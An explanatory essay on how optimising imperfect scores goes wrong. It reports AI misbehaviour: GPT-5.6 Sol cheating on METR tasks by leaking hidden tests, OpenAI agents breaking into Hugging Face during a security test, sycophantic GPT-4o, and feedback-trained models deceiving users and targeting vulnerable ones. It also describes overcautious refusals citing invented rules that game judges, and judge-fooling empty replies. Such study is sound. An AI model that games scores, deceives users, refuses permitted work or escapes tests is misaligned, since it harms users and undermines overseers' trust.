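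A language model that can interpret images rated drawings on several visual qualities. Optimisation raised the rating of a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle from 0.330 to 0.726, on a scale from 0 to 1. All five people who compared the optimised images with the original attempts preferred the optimised ones for each of the four goals. Moderate optimisation against an artificial judge therefore produced pictures that people liked better. The comparison doesn't show when further optimisation would stop producing pictures people prefer, because nobody pushed the ratings far higher and asked the five people again.

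### One set of runs, three results

People who measure AI systems have to decide what to do when a system exploits the score. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, faced this decision with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole.

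METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's abilities depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

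| Treatment of cheating | Length of task completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. That estimate is so uncertain because discarding the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

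METR could produce the first row only because its staff had looked at how the model got its results and had rules for what counted as cheating. The score alone would have supported the last row. METR also cautions that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not purely a property of the model. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication; METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

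In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

People noticed most of the failures described so far, and most of those had a fairly simple fix. That is encouraging, but the record would look the same if subtler failures had gone unnoticed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

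### Thirty points for a comment

Scores that stand for people's satisfaction are closer to the wish, but harder to check. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change how its News Feed ranked posts, to favour "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for our well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The company was trying to replace a crude measure of attention with a better proxy for what was good for its users.

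The Wall Street Journal described the scoring system in 2021, from leaked internal documents. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face five, and a substantial comment 30. Multipliers adjusted the points for how closely people were connected, but nothing in the formula measured whether they were glad to have had the conversation. Before the multipliers, a holiday photograph with 100 likes scored 100, while a post that started an argument with 20 substantial comments scored 600.

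Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards harsher messages. According to an internal report, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is the adversarial failure from Manheim and Garrabrant's list, since the parties wanted votes and had learned what the formula rewarded.

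The company later changed some of the weights, and by late 2020, more than two years after the original change, it had reduced the value of an angry reaction to zero. The Washington Post reported that the company's data scientists then found users seeing less misinformation and less graphic violence, with no loss of activity on the site.

A Facebook spokesman replied that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and the documents don't prove that it was. Zuckerberg said the change was meant to make users' lives better, but the documents mostly concern what people posted and saw, and they don't show whether users' lives went better or worse overall.

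### The thumbs-up button

Training on a simpler signal went wrong faster at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model that then answered most questions in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company thought this had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

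The update had scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The most useful warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no score recorded that impression. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up records how a reply strikes someone at the time. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how far this differs from the reply's effects. The 11 language models they studied endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and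 less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

If a willingness to make peace is good for people, this is direct evidence of a score and a true value moving in opposite directions. That willingness isn't always good, since some people in conflicts are in the right and some relationships aren't worth repairing. But the flattering models raised their ratings without finding out whether either was true in a given case.

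### Two users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined what happens when training optimises this kind of signal more strongly. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. The models learned to get good ratings by manipulating and deceiving users. For instance, a booking assistant told users it had made their reservation when the booking system had returned an error.

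The researchers then made only a small minority of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving well with everyone else. In one conversation, a model advised a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

Suppose ordinary users rate an honest answer at 7 and a manipulative one at 4, while vulnerable users rate the honest answer at 7 and the manipulative one at 10. An optimiser would then get the highest score by manipulating only the vulnerable users.

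| Policy | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.00 |
| Manipulates everyone | 4.12 |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable users | 7.06 |

Manipulating every user would be a poor policy, and a company would soon hear about it. Manipulating only vulnerable users raises the average rating by just 0.06 points, too little for anyone watching the average to notice, but an optimiser searching for the highest rating will still do it. Anyone who sampled 20 conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none with a vulnerable user.

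Adding ordinary safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some experiments but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem.

The experiments show that a model can find a small weakness in a score through ordinary training, without anyone pointing it out. Because the users were simulated and the researchers had decided in advance that some would reward harmful answers, the experiments don't measure how common such people are or how a commercial model treats them. The wisher's equivalent of this vulnerable minority might be a few of her own days. If S adds up her daily ratings and she is easy to please when lonely or drunk, a plan can raise S by targeting those evenings.

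### The shape of the decline

None of these cases shows how far a score can be optimised before true value suffers, because nobody had an independent measure of true value to compare it with. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton dealt with this by creating an artificial true value. They took a large program that scores written answers, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as correct by definition. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller programs to imitate those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well with the smaller programs, and tracked both those scores and the gold model's.

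The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and the imitation picks its favourite. The researchers measured how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

and found that the gold score, counted from its starting level, closely followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − βd)

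where α reflects how well the imitation works at first and β how quickly it fails. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers, or 7 bits of optimisation pressure. It falls back to its starting value at d = 4. Reaching that point by selection alone would take about 24 million answers, or 24.5 bits, if the curve continued that far. Picking from about 15,000 answers, a hundred times the number at the peak, would still give a higher gold score than no selection.

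The gold score generally peaked higher when the imitation had more parameters or more training data. The gold score also rose and then fell when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to get higher scores, but it followed a different formula.

Later studies found the same pattern and some ways to reduce it. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with some labels deliberately wrong, as human labels often are. They trained several imitations and combined their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. This almost eliminated the decline when they picked the highest-scoring of many answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that using several imitations helped, but it did not eliminate the problem because imitations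 with similar training shared some errors. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate scoring program.

The gold model is a program, so these curves compare one score with another rather than with anyone's real good. They also cover a modest range. The largest selections in the original study were from tens of thousands of answers, or about 16 bits, whereas a crude life plan with one yes-or-no choice a day would take 18,000 bits. The experiments support the view that an imperfect score has a best amount of optimisation, but they don't show where it lies for the wisher's score.

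### Asking people later

If immediate reactions are a poor guide, a company might measure how people fare over a longer period. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier by the end, to depend on it more and to socialise less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but they didn't control how much people used the chatbot, so the loneliness may have led to the heavy use instead of following from it.

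This ambiguity would matter to anyone who turned the finding into a score. If heavy use causes loneliness, a system that discourages long conversations will help. If lonely people talk more to chatbots, the same system will take away something they value and leave them as lonely as before. A randomised limit on use could help separate these explanations, but each such term in the score would need its own trial.

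Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried training a model directly on later judgements. In one of their tasks, a chatbot advises customers in an online shop. If customers rate the advice straight away, the chatbot can score well by implying that a product has features it lacks. The researchers instead simulated what would happen after the purchase and asked for a rating only then. Models trained on these later ratings misled customers less. In tests with real people, those who used these models made better choices and were more satisfied than those who used models trained on immediate ratings.

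This is the most hopeful result for the wisher, because it improves the score by changing when somebody judges, without listing everything that matters. It worked for a task in which people soon find out whether the product has the feature, and nearly everybody reacts to the answer in the same way. Doing the same for a choice of career would require simulating the following twenty years and deciding which of her later selves should give the rating.

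## Does a machine that understands the wish remove the problem?

Instead of choosing among her later selves, the wisher might let a language model judge. These models learn from enormous amounts of text about careers, marriages and regrets, and pick up a good deal of common sense. If someone asks one how to get her mother out of a burning building, it will tell her to call the fire brigade, not to blow up the gas main. The Outcome Pump went wrong because its user had to spell out everything he cared about, so a machine that already understands people seems to remove the problem.

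Her score could then be very simple:

S(x) = the model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how good plan x would be for her

This request is precise even under the original discussion's strict rules, because a language model is a program and the box can run it. She also wouldn't have to write much herself. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 60 gigabytes. That is more than Marklund and colleagues' formula required in all but the most extreme of the earlier examples, although only part of the file concerns what people value.

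Whether this score would work depends on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Prediction: the machine can predict what the person would approve of.
- Direction: the machine acts on that prediction.
- Robustness: the prediction stays accurate when something searches hard for plans that score well on it.

### Knowing without caring

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished what a machine can predict from what it aims for, with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering an argument that dangerous machines would be easy to make safe. According to that argument, a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to do much harm, and if a machine is clever enough to understand, its makers can simply tell it to be friendly.

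Bensinger replied that this gets the order of events wrong. Programmers have to give the machine a goal before it is clever enough to help them write one. Once it becomes clever, it may understand that they wanted something else, but it will still pursue the goal they wrote. Similarly, people can learn that sex evolved because it led to reproduction and still use contraceptives.

The box's knowledge of the wisher is equally useless to her if S doesn't refer to it. The box may be able to predict that she would hate the winning plan, but that prediction has no effect on a score that only counts years of good health. The box maximises whatever program she submits, so if she makes S the language model's rating, the box will maximise that rating. Developers of real machines can't set a goal this directly, because they try to instil goals through training and can't easily check which goals the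 machine has acquired.

In a 2023 discussion, Bensinger gave a reason to expect training to produce good predictions more easily than good goals. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, since faulty reasoning about chemistry will probably cause mistakes in biology too. But a machine whose goals ignore human welfare can predict eclipses as well as one whose goals include it. He imagined a machine that developers train to make diamonds, but whose actual goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds will serve that goal, it will make them throughout training, and its behaviour will not reveal the goal.

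Another participant objected that developers decide what training rewards, and that if half the examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as a factual error. This is a fair reply about conduct that appears in the examples, but it doesn't address the diamond case, where the right and wrong goals lead to the same conduct until the machine is in a new situation.

### A function that anyone can query

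Matthew Barnett began that discussion with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He agreed that MIRI's researchers had always expected a very capable machine to understand human values. He was addressing a different problem, how to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would. A machine that understands people doesn't necessarily provide this, since it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave answers that anyone could read and check, and Barnett found them generally reasonable. It also tended to do what he meant when his instructions were loosely worded.

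Barnett argued that MIRI had expected this function to be hard to obtain. He quoted a 2016 paper by Nate Soares, also of MIRI, which said that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He thought that if language models were already close to doing this, MIRI should conclude that aligning AI was easier than it had believed. He didn't claim that anyone had worked out how to make a machine care about the function's answers.

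One participant summarised Barnett as claiming that a very short message can now point to human values, namely the instruction to run GPT and ask it what's good. Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short message, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others objected that a stranger on the phone lacks context and thinks slowly, whereas a machine could consult a built-in language model about every step of a plan.

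The objection is a good one in the wisher's case, because her box can't contact anyone but can run a model on trillions of plans. But every plan it checks is another chance to find one that the model scores too highly.

Soares and Barnett disagreed about how good the function has to be. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at identifying what is robustly worth optimising for. Soares replied that ordinary people can't do this themselves, at least not directly and in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimiser. When Barnett asked whether anyone can, Soares answered that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a way to find the answer instead of giving it, provided that the result needn't be in a form that suits such an optimiser. Barnett thought it unreasonable to require better judgement than an ordinary person's. Soares wanted something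 that would stay correct under a far more powerful search, which a language model might not provide even if it matched ordinary human judgement.

### What has to go into the goal

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* because people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand human values. He pointed out that the device in the story isn't an AI. The essay is about how much information a machine's goal must contain, which is separate from what the machine can predict.

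In a longer comment, Yudkowsky suggested that the amount might be a few tens of thousands of bits. He used 13,333 as a stand-in and said that anything between a hundred and a billion would pose roughly the same problem. 13,333 bits is about 1,700 characters of ordinary text, or roughly 300 words, and a billion bits is 125 megabytes. He added that the essay doesn't claim the information is difficult to supply, and leaves open the possibility that people could do it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. His wider argument, made elsewhere, is that getting any such information into a superintelligence's goals is hard. He compared the gap between a machine's beliefs and its preferences to the philosopher David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought".

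Barnett answered that language models carry out instructions as people intend them, which is more than understanding them. Another commenter agreed but mentioned exceptions. For example, one model kept writing rhyming poems when asked for unrhymed ones, although it might well have known the difference.

Yudkowsky's defence of the essay is convincing, because the story doesn't depend on the Outcome Pump failing to predict what its user would say. But it doesn't refute Barnett's narrower point. Someone who has a program that rates outcomes correctly can supply all 13,333 bits by giving the Pump that program. For the wisher, the dispute is about whether the ratings stay correct when the Pump maximises them.

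### Solving problems as people do

In January 2025, a LessWrong user asked whether language models had solved the problem in Yudkowsky's essay. John Wentworth replied that people might mean two things by this, one being that the models answer questions about wishes much as a person would. He argued that if such answers were enough, a person could have supplied them all along, but that people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be safe to optimise.

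They might instead mean that the models solve problems the way people do. Wentworth accepted that this deals with the hidden complexity of a wish, as long as people keep using the models that way. A model that imitates human advice suggests the fire brigade because people do. If developers train it heavily to get results, or build it into a larger system that searches for solutions, its plans may no longer resemble human ones, and each new method needs its own check.

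He gave the example of a very large organisation made up of language models. One department has to put out the fire, and nobody has told it that a grandmother is inside. It chooses an efficient method, collapsing the house to smother the flames. This could happen even if every model in the organisation had ordinary opinions about grandmothers.

The same model can be safe as an adviser and dangerous as a score. Suppose that once in every million attempts, the model writes a terrible plan that it would rate above all its good ones. The wisher asks for some number of plans and takes the highest-rated one.

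| Plans compared | Chance that a terrible plan wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The model rates plans the same way in every row. With one plan, she is protected because the model rarely writes terrible plans. With ten million, her protection depends entirely on the model rating the worst of them correctly. The box would protect her even less, because it searches every possible plan, including those no model or person would ever write.

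### Winning marks without merit

Developers already use language models as scoring functions, partly because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. A model acting as a judge can grade thousands of answers an hour, and other models can train on its grades. Several recent experiments show what happens when those grades are exploited or optimised.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, were training a model to answer questions when they accidentally discovered a weakness in the second model they were using as a judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the first model's reply, and only had to check whether the reply matched the answer. During one run, the replies shrank to a few words that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge marked them as correct.

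The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty replies: blanks, punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. The table gives the results for a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Empty replies accepted, on average | Most successful empty reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
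| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| A 7-billion-parameter judge, retrained by the researchers | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models may do better than most of these, and the best judges in the table did well. But the task was far easier than judging a life, because the judge was given the correct answer. The rates also varied with the questions, and on another set GPT-o1 accepted one of the empty phrases 10.8% of the time. Asking judges to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote of several judgements, didn't reliably help.

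Retraining the judge largely fixed the weakness. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train an earlier judge. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten empty replies, though none of these appeared in the added examples. The smaller judge also agreed closely with people about ordinary answers. So developers can repair this kind of weakness once they know about it. But the wisher would have to find and repair every such weakness before she submitted her one question.

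The empty replies also came from a fixed list. A search that adjusts its inputs to suit the judge can be more effective. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), one judge gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to 37.7% of answers that deserved low marks. Adding optimised text to the answers raised that share to 80.9%.

### A refusal that beats a poem

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of robustness. It used the same design as the earlier experiments on over-optimisation. A strong language model was the gold standard, and smaller judges learned to reproduce its marks, from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a mark immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A trainee model then learned to score well with one of these judges.

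With the judges that marked immediately, the trainee followed the familiar pattern: its marks from its own judge kept rising while its marks from the gold standard began to fall. With the reasoning judges, both sets of marks rose, and those from the gold standard ended up very high. Anyone who looked only at the marks would have concluded that better judges had solved the problem.

The researchers also read the answers and found that the trainee had learned to refuse requests, cite invented rules that the requests supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. The gold standard gave these answers high marks, although its instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win marks. The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On a public test of creative writing, with GPT-4.1 as judge, a small model trained this way beat Google's Gemini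 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models, in effect by giving elaborate refusals instead of pieces of writing.

All these judges could presumably have answered that someone who requests a poem wants a poem. Their predictions were good for ordinary answers, but training found answers for which their marks were badly wrong. A second, stronger judge didn't catch the problem because it had the same weakness. The wisher would face the same problem if she checked the box's plan with a different language model, since models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

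Testing the judges beforehand wouldn't have given much warning either. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers. After training, the two types of judge differed much less in their agreement than they had before, yet the models that learned from them behaved very differently. A judge's accuracy on a thousand familiar life plans would be similarly weak evidence about the plan a search selects.

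These results don't show that every language model fails under every amount of optimisation. In the pelican experiment, moderate optimisation against a model's ratings produced drawings that people preferred. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained were fairly small, and a newer gold standard might have rejected the refusals. But the trainee was also small, with 8 billion parameters, and it still found a weakness in much larger judges, while the box would have the intelligence of a million Einsteins to search for one.

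### The Genie coefficient

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or buying things. For most users, the pressing question is whether it does what they meant. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) propose a measure of the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

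Requests are always incomplete. A 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores gives an example in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. A friend would know that the question was about something to drink.

Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure, which can occur in the same task. In a Dionysus failure, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, the agent follows the words of the request but produces something the user never wanted. For example, an agent asked to stop spam calls might change the user's phone number. In a golem failure, named after the clay guardian of Prague, the agent produces the right result by unacceptable means. For example, an agent asked to book a seat on a full flight might break into the airline's database and force the reservation through.

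Their standard, which comes from the law, is whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. People would have to judge this, and the answer may depend on the situation, so a test could repeat the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. Plain errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, don't count as genie's mistakes.

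Developers would build the test by putting agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. They would score each agent on its worst behaviour and weight failures by the harm they would cause. Suppose one agent fails in 1 task out of 100, with a harm of 1 each time, and another fails in 1 out of 1,000, with a harm of 1,000. The second fails less often, but its average harm per task is 1, compared with 0.01 for the first. The test would also have to record whether agents finish their work, because an agent could avoid misreading requests by refusing them all.

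The Genie coefficient is so far a proposal. Schneier and Raghavan give no formula for it and have not measured it in any agents. One reader of their essay doubted that a sealed copy would stay sealed, and pointed to the OpenAI agents that had just escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face.

If somebody builds the test, it will mostly measure direction, since it will show whether agents act on what they understand about ordinary requests. It will be less useful for measuring robustness, especially if developers start training agents to do well on it. Replacing the human judges with a language model would make the test cheaper, but would bring back the weaknesses that Zhao, Liu and their colleagues found. The legal standard also works better for requests about flights and coffee than for a wish about a whole life, because reasonable people broadly agree on what "get me a coffee"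 means but not on "give me the best life". The wisher also wants to know what would be best for her.

### What would change their minds?

Barnett asked Soares to make a falsifiable prediction by naming a kind of moral judgement that people can make but models still wouldn't be able to make by, say, 2028. Soares instead proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990, then asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to suggest defining the goal indirectly, for instance by what people would want after careful reflection. A model that did so would have recognised for itself how hard it is to name the goal directly. Soares admitted that this test was only loosely related to the ability in dispute. It also wouldn't show what happens when a machine maximises a proposed goal.

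Barnett also described two possible developments and asked Yudkowsky whether either would contradict his theory. In one, a model about as capable as the top 1% of people handles remote jobs and projects lasting months, follows instructions as intended, and lets people change it or switch it off. In the other, AI systems automate much of scientific research, the resulting technology can copy a strawberry cell by cell, and humanity is still alive. Both would be good evidence that developers can direct very capable machines. But the first would be little evidence of robustness if the model still solved problems in a human way, because Wentworth made its safety conditional on that.

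Bensinger wanted to see a specific way to use a model's grasp of language to solve a substantial part of the alignment problem. One critic suggested making systems reason in ordinary text so that people can read their thoughts. Bensinger accepted that such ideas might help a little but doubted that they solved a major part of the problem. Another participant said he would be more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, make language models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards.

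Wentworth holds that evidence about one way of using a model doesn't automatically carry over to another, so the wisher would need to test her own method. She could have a powerful search find the plans a model rates highest for something small with quick results, such as a week's holiday, and then ask the people who took the holidays how they went. If the highest-rated plans kept turning out best as the search grew stronger, that would support Barnett's optimism, but if the holidays got worse while the ratings rose, that would support Soares's stricter standard.

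## Can one ask the optimiser for less?

If the holidays got worse as the search grew stronger, the obvious response would be to search less hard. The wisher could also set a more modest target than the best possible life, or ask about something much smaller than a life. Researchers have worked out versions of all three ideas, with proofs about how much harm some of the versions can do.

### Drawing from trusted plans

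In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a limited kind of search called a quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan's chance of being drawn before scores are considered. These chances might reflect how likely a person would be to choose each plan. The quantiliser ranks the plans by S, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, with the same relative chances as in the base distribution.

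The wisher's base might be the plans that experienced advisers would write for someone in her position. With q at 0.01, she could collect 10,000 such plans, keep the 100 with the highest scores and pick one of those at random. With q at 1, she would follow a randomly chosen adviser's plan. As q approaches zero, she would get the highest-scoring plan that any adviser might write.

This method has a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with the score. Let P(x) be the chance of plan x in the base, and Q(x) its chance after the selection. Plans outside the top fraction now have no chance, and those inside it become 1/q times as likely as before. So for every plan,

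Q(x) ≤ P(x) ÷ q

Now let c(x) be the harm that plan x would do, which can be zero or any positive number. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base

If one plan in a million in the base is harmful and q is 0.01, the risk of picking a harmful plan is at most one in ten thousand. It gets that high only if every harmful plan scores in the top 1%. Collecting more plans doesn't raise this limit, whereas someone who takes the highest-rated plan out of ten million is almost certain to get a harmful one if the score overrates all the harmful plans. The limit also holds if the score's errors have heavy tails, because a plan's chance of being picked rises at most 100-fold, however badly the score overrates it.

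Picking the best of 100 random plans has the same limit, since no plan is more than 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a single random draw. The wisher could therefore use the box as it is, by giving it 100 randomly drawn plans to choose from. But the quantiliser achieves a higher average score under the same limit. If scores follow a bell curve, its plans average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. No method with the same limit can average higher, because the quantiliser already gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows.

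*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that shows the effect of q. A language model gives one of three answers. Two ordinary ones, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6, each come up 49% of the time. The third comes up 2% of the time and has a true value of only 0.4. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so a maximiser always picks the worst answer. A quantiliser would get these results from the same numbers:

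| q | Chance of the worst answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

As with Goldilocks' Law, selection helps up to a point and then does harm. Choosing q well here requires knowing roughly how rare the bad answer is.

The wisher may lose little by searching less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a model in which the true values of answers follow a bell curve. Even a judge who knew those values and picked the best of N answers would get, on average, an answer at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Picking from a million answers instead of 100 gives less than twice the gain. The wisher would lose much more by searching less if a few plans were enormously better than the rest.

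### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on how safe the base is. If one in 200 of the advisers' plans ends in disaster, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 could raise the risk to 50%. MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Life plans often include such actions, like starting a business, marrying or having children.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how much this matters. He treats the true value of an action as its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose that the hidden part is never positive and averages −k in the base. Then the quantiliser's average true value is at least

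average score − k/q

If k is 0.01 and the top 1% of plans have an average score of 9, their average true value is at least 8. But if the hidden part can be as high as +1, the guaranteed minimum falls to −91. For example, the hidden part could be +1 for 99% of the advisers' plans and −100 for the other 1%. Its average would still be −0.01, so the advisers would look trustworthy, but if the harmful plans had the highest scores, the quantiliser would pick only those. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only copying the base has any guarantee.

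Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a pinball program could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than a maximiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation on only one, in which a robot had to hop forwards. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. This may be because a program trained on a few hundred recorded games only approximates the quantiliser in the theorem.

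Repeated use adds to the risk. If the wisher draws a new plan every day for fifty years, each with a one-in-ten-thousand risk of being harmful, her chance of at least one harmful plan is about 84%. Separate choices can also combine into something the base would almost never produce. Suppose a quantiliser with q at 0.5 picks each letter of an email in turn. No letter becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular text of 1,000 letters may become up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Drawing a complete plan in one go avoids this, but with q at 0.01 it applies less than 7 bits of optimisation pressure to her whole life.

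The limit also applies to excellent plans. If an adviser would think of a wonderful plan only once in a billion attempts, the quantiliser picks it at most once in ten million. To find that plan reliably, she would need a value of q so small that the guarantee against harm became useless. The quantiliser will never pick a cure for her migraines that no adviser could have suggested.

### Good enough, or exactly enough

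Satisficing means accepting any plan whose score meets a threshold. The highest-scoring plan always passes if any plan does. If the wisher asks for an average mood rating of at least 5 out of 6, a program that enters a 6 every time passes. The threshold doesn't determine which of the passing plans she gets, so her safety depends on how the machine chooses among them.

She could ask for the plan most likely to reach the threshold, but then the box would be maximising again, with the probability of success as the new score. It might keep her indoors for fifty years to remove the last small risk that her average falls short.

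MIRI also mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold. A quantiliser is less likely to do so if plans that hand decisions to a maximiser are very rare in its base. That protection depends on what people ordinarily do. If most advisers start telling their clients to let an AI agent run their affairs, such plans will be common in the base.

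The SatisfIA project, led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that handles several measures at once. The user specifies a set of acceptable totals, called an aspiration. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the measures into one number, because the set already includes the trade-offs the user accepts.

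The agent first works out which totals are still achievable from each situation. It then chooses actions that keep the aspiration within reach, and adjusts the remaining target after each one. Suppose the wisher wants six evenings with friends in the next fortnight. A quiet first week would include one evening with friends and a busy first week would include four. In the second week she can manage anything from none to five. After a quiet week the agent would aim for five evenings, and after a busy week for two. Both plans reach six, so the agent can choose between them on other grounds, such as which disturbs her life less. A maximiser would have to pick the busy week and then five more evenings.

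Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will meet the aspiration if the agent's world model is correct and the aspiration was achievable. They also assume that the agent can never return to an earlier situation, which is true if the date is part of the situation's description. But the guarantee covers only expected totals. A plan that risked everything on a coin toss between twelve evenings with friends and none would still average six and meet the aspiration, so the agent needs additional rules to avoid extremes.

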